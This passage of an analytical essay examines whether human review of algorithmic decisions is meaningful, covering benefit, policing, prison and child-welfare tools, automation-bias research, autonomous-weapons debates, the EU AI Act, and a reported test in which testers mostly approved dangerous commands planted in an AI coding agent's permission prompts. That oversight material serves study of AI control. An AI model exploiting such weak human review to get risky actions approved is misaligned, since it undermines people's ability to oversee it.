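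That figure misses some departures, because caseworkers sometimes adjusted the answers to get the profile they wanted. The record would then show the caseworker agreeing with the software, although she had chosen the profile herself.

Nobody can say how many of the Polish recommendations were wrong. The law required help that suited the person's needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, without analysing what people needed or estimating their chances of finding work. According to a 2018 article from the German internet research institute HIIG, the actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the scheme breached data protection standards because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, listed the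 data it used. The government withdrew the tool the following year.

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate whether a man who has abused his partner will do so again, and the woman's protection depends on the result. Officers can raise the score by hand. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, gives the same figure. Spanish officials also gave it in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, which carries the findings of a New York Times investigation. The figures may match because police practice barely changed in ten years, or because the later sources repeated the old number.

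Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of reoffending, violence in prison, self-harm and failure to return from leave. When Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, spoke to AlgorithmWatch for *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 staff used it daily, including around 100 "validators" who decided each inmate's final risk level. Camps said the validators' level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

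This was an official's estimate, not a count, and it concerned the risk level rather than the decision to release someone. Camps stressed that the rating doesn't determine whether an inmate gets out. A prison could therefore accept every rating and still use its own judgment about parole.

An official audit of RisCanvi, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), has since recommended a new model or at least new cut-off points between risk levels. Experts had chosen the weights for three of the five risks in 2010, and nobody had revised them. In February 2025, Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reported that Catalonia planned to update the tool that year.

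The most useful field evidence may come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a screening tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Call workers see the score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, as Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Unlike the agreement rates, this finding concerns cases where the tool was wrong.

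### Why the same rate can describe very different offices

Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 claims and override 50 recommendations. Every claim has one right answer, either payment or refusal, so each override either corrects an error or creates one.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
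| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| B | 400 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 350 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 100 |

All three offices have a 95% agreement rate, but staff in office A do their job perfectly, staff in office B miss seven errors out of eight, and staff in office C double the number of wrong decisions. A claimant who knew only the agreement rate could not tell the offices apart.

The Spanish and Catalan tools make serious mistakes, but it is hard to say how many staff should have caught. The Star reports that 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, have reported further harm. A judicial review examined 98 killings in which 55 of the victims had a negligible or low rating. However, if most women receive low ratings, many of the deaths will be among them even when the tool ranks women's risk correctly. A death also doesn't show that the officer who took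 the original report had any reason to raise the score.

Dribia Data Research compared RisCanvi's predictions with what happened to people who left prison in 2015. About 30% had reoffended by 2020, and the full version of the tool had rated 81% of those reoffenders as medium or low risk for reoffending in general. At those rates, about 300 of every 1,000 people leaving prison would reoffend, and the tool would have rated 244 of them as medium or low risk. If staff changed 5% of all ratings, they could have raised at most 50 of those 244 to high risk.

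Staff did not necessarily overlook something in the other 194 cases. People rated medium risk can still reoffend, and there may have been nothing in their files to suggest a higher rating. The error rate also depends on which ratings count as warnings. In a 2014 report that included medium ratings, an earlier version of RisCanvi had flagged 77% of reoffenders, but 82% of its warnings were false.

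None of these agreement rates comes with a count of the cases in which the file itself showed that the tool was wrong.

### What experiments have found

Green describes two kinds of error found in decades of psychological research on automation bias. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Experts make both, and training and explicit instructions to check the system do not eliminate them.

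Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a person. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 participants. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The other two experiments produced the same result.

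This result is more compatible with the older research than it seems. People can rely too heavily on algorithms and equally heavily on human experts, in which case the comparison would show no difference. The result gives some support to courts that treat software like any other adviser, but it doesn't show that officials check the advice they get from either source.

In the second experiment, 904 people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to bias after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the public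 in other ways, and the experiment could not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the scandal.

If selective deference happens in real offices, an ordinary override rate could hide it. A benefits officer might override 5% of refusals overall, but 8% for claimants she finds sympathetic and 2% for everyone else.

Experimental results also depend on who takes part. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) used a variant of RisCanvi and gave the same tasks to online crowdworkers and to participants specifically targeted by the researchers. The targeted participants predicted more accurately. Studies that use only crowdworkers may therefore underestimate what trained officials can do, though these studies also don't reproduce an official's workload.

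### The Colorado child welfare teams

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of officials at work, which are much rarer than survey experiments. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, met to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomised trial, the county gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would leave home for foster care or another placement within two years. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which had scores.

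Caseworkers had instructions to discuss the report and form an initial view before looking at the score. If the score matched their view, they moved on. One said a match meant "you're good". They paid attention to very high and very low scores, but called those in the middle "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a flaw in it. They suggested, for example, that it gave too much weight to a family's history or took no account of the new report.

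Only two scores changed a decision. In both cases the team had meant to take no action, then saw a high score (16 and 20). The researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions. With so few scored reports, they could have missed a modest effect, and in the larger trial, teams with access to the scores investigated slightly more high-risk cases.

These caseworkers were plainly exercising their own judgment rather than rubber-stamping the scores, but they weren't always right to dismiss them. Some wrongly thought that the tool used parents' criminal records, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

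The caseworkers' working conditions were very different from the benefits officer's. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, about five times as long as she has for a claim. They worked in groups and saw the tool's score last, and the score came without a recommendation. We can't tell from the recordings which of these differences mattered most. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

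### What makes officials depart more or less often

The Colorado teams and the Polish job centres suggest that the setting matters at least as much as the official's character. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, traces caseworkers' oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, most of which a manager can change without hiring anyone new.

An officer with only two minutes for a claim may miss a reason to depart from the recommendation. According to text from the Eticas audit in the AI Incident Database, Spanish officers raised fewer VioGén scores when they felt overworked. This evidence is at best suggestive, because the auditors could see little of police practice and their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. But the finding is what one would expect, since accepting a score requires no further work.

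**Difficulty of checking.** An agency usually buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that spotting mistakes can be harder than making the prediction. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Showing people how a system works does not reliably help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which transparency made them worse at finding errors.

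Language models add a problem that override rates cannot measure. The Home Office's Asylum Policy Search tool, which Open Rights Group says came into full use in July 2025, answers caseworkers' questions about country policy documents. It doesn't recommend a decision, so a caseworker has nothing to override, even when its answer leaves out a passage that would have helped an applicant. An office would instead have to count how often staff checked the original document and found a mistake.

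Officials need to distrust a tool in the right cases, and raising or lowering their trust across the board won't achieve that. Green's survey of the research finds that people often discount accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. The Colorado teams made a rough attempt to separate useful results from useless ones by habitually ignoring middling scores. Their rule had some basis, because children with scores below 9 all had less than a 5% predicted chance of a placement, while a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

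Fear of blame may affect the direction of overrides more than their number. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges are probably more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone harmless. Both changes of mind in Colorado were towards investigating, and Spanish officers' adjustments raised the risk score. Martínez Cristóbal argues that pressure to be cautious, together with automation bias, has led staff who use VioGén and RisCanvi to set their own judgment aside. But that study relied on legal sources, technical evaluations and official documents, which are better evidence of the pressure than of what individual staff were thinking.

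The pressure on a benefits officer depends on which mistakes her managers notice. If auditors look for overpayments and nobody reviews refusals, she will find it safer to override a recommendation to approve than a recommendation to refuse.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Its training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its report *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

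The Home Office told the ICO that staff can accept or reject the recommendations and have no targets for doing either. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a target for the number of cases completed could also discourage rejections if they take longer. Suppose the benefits officer needs five minutes to write a reason for each departure. If she disagrees with the program about six of her 200 claims, rejecting those recommendations takes half an hour that her timetable doesn't allow for.

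How much the IPIC rule affects officials is still unknown. Privacy International's account gives no rejection rate, and a before-and-after comparison would also need a rate from a period when staff had to explain both accepting and rejecting recommendations, or neither. Outsiders also can't easily judge the recommendations. In ICO's *Home Office* (2024), the regulator accepted that the department could withhold parts of the tool's rules to protect immigration controls. Privacy International complained to the regulator in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool that deals with electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on their unlawful use.

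Poland had a similar rule, and Allegheny County has required both a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Making officials explain their overrides should prevent some bad decisions if they often depart from good advice because of prejudice or a hunch, but it will also discourage some good departures.

An office could require a reason for every decision, although busy staff might soon resort to a stock sentence, as Canadian visa officers did. It could instead hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a preliminary view. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and the Colorado teams worked in roughly this order. But the officer then has to do most of the work before the program can help, so the office saves much less time.

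### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

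If Green is right, requiring human oversight may be harmful as well as ineffective, because it makes a bad tool seem safe enough to use. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case the presence of a judge is not enough to justify using it.

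He also thinks oversight moves blame from the people who choose a tool to the people who have to use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology. The detective had done a poor job, but the department's leaders had decided to use a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

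This argument casts doubt on agreement rates as a legal standard. Some regulators have suggested that officials who agree with a tool too often are not really deciding. Green replies that if a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If an office told staff to override at least 5% of recommendations, they would meet that quota, and the office could end up like office C.

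Green proposes that agencies should have to publish a report justifying an algorithm before they use it. The report would explain why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the tool is reliable and that the planned oversight works. The agency could not use the tool until the public had reviewed the report and it had been approved. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, might be unacceptable however well they worked. He also thinks algorithms are a poor fit for decisions that require officials to balance a prediction against other considerations, as many discretionary powers do.

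### How far the argument goes

The Allegheny evaluation counts against the strongest version of Green's claim, because staff there corrected many errors. Green acknowledges this but cites other research in which wrong advice made experts' decisions worse. The two findings are compatible, because how well people catch errors probably depends on the kind of error. A call worker looking at a family's records may notice a score that makes no sense, but a doctor looking at an ambiguous image may have no better guide than the software.

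It is also unclear what makes an override bad. Green describes judges' departures from release recommendations as detrimental because they increased detention, often more for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The racial gap is hard to defend. But Green also says that pretrial tools don't cover everything a judge must weigh. A departure could therefore be a proper use of discretion even if it looks like a mistake when one measures only what the tool predicts.

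Imperfect oversight may also be better than none. If the benefits officer catches ten of 30 wrong refusals, ten people get their money, though the office shouldn't advertise her as a reliable safeguard. Green objects to treating an official's presence as sufficient reason to adopt a tool, and that objection still applies when she corrects ten refusals. He does not want agencies to remove officials and leave algorithms to run alone.

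Others put more faith in improving the conditions of oversight. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection paper, recommends training, explainable decisions, clear interfaces and operators with the right expertise and intentions. Most of these measures are sensible, but the experiments Green cites suggest that explanations can backfire. An office that adopts them all would still need to test whether its staff catch more errors. Green considers it an open question how much oversight could improve.

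### Testing the system or testing the decision

A benefits office could run such a test before its program went live. It would take closed claims on which experienced officers agree and attach recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong. One group of officers would see no recommendation, another would see it at the start, and a third would see it only after recording their own view. All of them would have to work at the pace the office intends to set, because results at 50 claims a day are a poor guide to results at 200.

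The office would count how many wrong recommendations the officers corrected and how many correct ones they wrongly changed. If they caught 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a range of about 61% to 92% to allow for chance. If they caught three, it would be 10%, with a range of about 2% to 27%. Even with a test this small, the office could tell whether the officers' review was something like a safeguard or hardly one at all.

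Judicial review usually starts with one claimant and one refusal. A 10% result would be strong evidence that the office's arrangements don't work, but it wouldn't prove that the officer ignored this claimant's letter. An 80% result wouldn't help the office much if, according to its logs, she never opened the letter. System-wide data can still support an individual claim, as in *Velesaca*, and Kazim and Tomlinson's complex challenges depend on such data.

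Examining decisions one at a time also leaves most errors uncorrected. If 30 of 1,000 claimants are wrongly refused and two sue, the court can deal with only those two cases. Testing the program before deployment might have protected all 30, including those who would never have found out that it was wrong. But the office could not have learned from any test that the woman who was in hospital was there, so someone needs to read what she wrote.

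The two approaches can favour different officers. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes in 1,000 claims. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes ten wrong decisions. A more conscientious colleague corrects six of the mistakes but also overrides 20 correct recommendations, and so makes 24 wrong decisions. The first officer has better outcomes, although she considered none of the claims and her refusals are open to challenge. An agency that prefers her results has a reason to ask the legislature for the power to automate these decisions.

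## What does meaningful human control in AI safety add to the legal test?

Meaningful human control is the idea that a system's actions should respond to human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person. It comes from debates on autonomous weapons, where people worried about an operator who approves whatever the machine proposes, much as the benefits officer signs refusals. The idea can be used to test everyone around an official, from program designers to the managers who set the pace of work. It can't replace the legal test, though, because an office could have meaningful human control without anyone having considered a particular claim.

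### The dispute over who must approve an attack

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had three main objections. Machines might fail to tell civilians from combatants. It might be wrong for a machine to decide who dies, even if it decided well. And after an unlawful killing, there might be nobody to hold responsible. Many governments and scholars accepted that humans should therefore keep "meaningful" control over lethal force, but disagreed about what that required.

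Some scholars thought a human operator had to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Roorda thought commanders could keep control through careful planning, by following NATO's targeting procedures and using a weapon only where it would behave as they intended. This disagreement resembles the argument in *Ealing*, where the Court of Appeal reasoned similarly to Roorda about the Audit Commission's choice of method.

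In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take a position between these two. They agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance, through choices made much earlier. But following a procedure is not enough if the commander doesn't understand the weapon, because an order to assess it doesn't make the commander able to do so. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians are nearby, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether an enemy could tamper with it.

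### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of a system, which they call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the facts behind them changed. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this condition despite its good record. It was tracking the snow that appeared in most of its training pictures of wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

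The benefits program could have the same fault. Suppose it treats missed appointments as a sign that a claimant isn't cooperating. This may usually be right, but it is wrong about the woman who was in hospital. The tracking condition applies to the program and the officer together, so they could still meet it if the officer reads the woman's letter and acts on it. If the officer signs without reading the letter, the claim fails whether the woman was in hospital or on holiday.

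An office could test for this by taking some closed files, adding a hospital letter to half of them, and seeing whether officers decide those claims differently. Officers may lawfully give such a letter little weight, so the result need not change every time. But if it never changed across 100 files, the office would have good reason to think the letters made no difference.

A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it is in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for one person to understand the system and another to understand the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that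 responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, the supplier's engineers might know that the program has no field for hospital stays but assume that officers read the letters. The officer might know that she answers for her refusals but assume that the program has taken account of the whole file.

An arrangement can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a manager knows that the program ignores hospital stays, accepts that claimants may blame her for it, and tells officers to read every letter. The officers don't read every letter because they have 200 claims a day. The manager meets the tracing condition, but the refusals don't track the claimants' circumstances.

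Now suppose the supplier fixes the program so that it responds correctly to hospital stays and everything else the statute makes relevant. The engineers who did this have since left, the managers never understood the program, and the officer signs whatever it recommends. The decisions track the right reasons, but nobody meets the tracing condition. If Parliament changed the benefit rules, nobody would be able to tell that the program no longer followed them.

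If the manager likes the missing field because it saves money, the theory implies that the manager has meaningful control over the unfair refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot obey the laws of war. They conclude that she has meaningful control because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. This is consistent with their wider view, since they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acting well.

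*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an argument for a stricter condition, that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on and not just to what actually motivates them. Administrative law is closer to this view because the statute determines which matters an official must consider. A manager cannot make a hospital stay irrelevant by leaving it off a form.

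### Turning the idea into rules

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

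According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, killing someone, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This wording has the same weakness as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. An operator who pressed a button whenever a light came on would have intervened in some sense, and the description itself sets no minimum level of intervention.

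EJIL:Talk! raises a different problem with the description, which covers weapons and components "operating together". That could include a loose network where a different sensor finds the target each time. It may be impossible to say in advance which parts of such a network make up the weapon, and that would also make it harder to find one person who understands the whole system.

A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed negotiations, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to start by the end of the year. According to the treaty advocate Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the final draft dropped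 the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" after Russia objected to them.

The European Union has gone further for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

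- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Nearly all of this concerns what people are able to do. If the benefits program counted as high-risk, its supplier could provide a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the officer could still sign 200 refusals without reading them. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

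The duty on automation bias is particularly weak, because knowing about the bias does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The supplier writes the warning, but the benefits office decides how many claims its officers handle each day, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for each claim.

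Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act that year postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, they will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. For systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products, they will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Some high-risk systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

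### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Software developers who use AI agents already face a situation like the benefits officer's. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may need a person's permission for each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these permission prompts.

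Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

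Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less at stake than they would have had on their own projects. The decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes did not change. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

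The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a second tester to the first, without the check, would have brought a larger gain, but the two would together have caught only about 25%, assuming both reviewed every command and their mistakes were independent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

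About 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. In doing so, they approved future commands in bulk, before anyone had seen them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. So they will disagree with it, at least when they are considering a single proposal about how to do the work rather than another in a long series of technical requests. The comparison isn't exact, since someone may reject a good plan to change a detail. But it suggests that the benefits officer might think harder about one disputed point in each of 20 claims than about 200 requests for a signature.

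*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when there is more to review. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

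| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, because good code may need no comment. But if reviewers had kept reading as closely as before, the extra reviews would probably have produced more comments. They seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have approved the remaining pull requests without reading them closely.

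He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in code quality, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people missed, or perhaps the human comments had never prevented many serious faults. But they warn that their measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems, so they could not rule out that quality had suffered.

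### Catching errors and considering people

Safety researchers and administrative lawyers agree that a person who can't make real use of the power to say no doesn't have control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone may be "in the loop" and still lack the information, the options or the mental capacity to respond properly. Sales's check for officials and the ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement include many of the same requirements, and the judges in *Carrascalao* objected that a minister had too little time. *Blackburn* is an exception, because an unused veto was enough in that case.

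AI safety and the legal test differ on what the person is for. Safety researchers mostly want errors to be caught, whether by a person or a machine. Suppose an automated checker caught 89% of the program's wrong refusals and the benefits officer caught 14%. A safety engineer would rely on the checker and move the officer to more useful work. A court could not approve of this if the statute requires the officer to decide. Every claimant is entitled to have the officer consider the claim, even if the program was right to refuse it, whereas nobody has a similar right to have a person consider a command to delete a file.

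An office could even meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions and still act unlawfully. Suppose its program responds to every relevant reason, and a manager understands the program and accepts responsibility for what it does. The officer named in the statute signs the refusals unread. The decisions satisfy the tracking condition, because the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. The manager satisfies the tracing condition. But the officer has not decided anything, so the refusals are unlawful even if a court withholds a remedy.

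An arrangement can satisfy the law even if a safety engineer would reject it. An officer who reads each file closely and makes many poor but reasonable decisions has exercised her discretion. Her errors may also be hard to count, because two sensible officers could reach different answers on the same claim, whereas the planted command in Anthropic's test was clearly dangerous. An office can measure how often its staff catch plain mistakes, but there may be no correct answer in the cases where discretion matters most.

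Some people in the weapons debate object to a machine deciding who dies, even if it never hits a civilian. A claimant who wants a person to consider her claim is asking for something similar, with much less at stake. The tracking and tracing conditions don't cover this objection, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whether a highly autonomous weapon could meet both.

The main dispute is whether such consideration matters apart from its results. A claimant may care more about getting the money than about who thought about her claim, and an office that insists on careful reading may take months longer to pay everyone. But a person can respond to circumstances that the program's designers didn't foresee, and an office's error figures may not include these if its test cases leave them out. An office could try to get both speed and human consideration by changing which claims the program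 handles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet the cyclists they can't deal with. Similarly, an office could send every claim with a letter attached to an officer who sees no recommendation.

### Does the human step only shift the blame?

Critics object that a person who approves a system's actions may give an organisation someone to blame without giving it any more control. In Anthropic's test, 910 people approved a dangerous command. If the commands had been real, the logs would have contained a human approval for each one. Green makes a similar complaint about requiring officials to oversee government algorithms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven share this concern and add that blaming people who lacked control is unfair and may be hard to enforce in court.

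They reply that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame afterwards. It does not always lead to the person nearest to the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to make choices at the time of a crash, but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink. A pilot should check that an aircraft's automatic systems will allow safe flying, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, and the responsibility may lie with them if they have failed to do their part.

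On this view, the benefits officer should tell her managers if two minutes and 24 seconds is too short for a file with medical reports. If they keep the target at 200 files a day, they bear most of the responsibility for unread letters. Judicial review also limits the unfairness to her. A court that sets aside a refusal requires the authority to decide again and does not punish the officer who signed it, though her managers could still discipline her for it.

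The reply works only if the person who accepts responsibility can also change how the office runs. An office could train a manager in the program's limits and put her name on every policy, but give her no say over the daily target. She would understand the problem and expect to answer for it, but the officers would still be signing claims they had no time to read.
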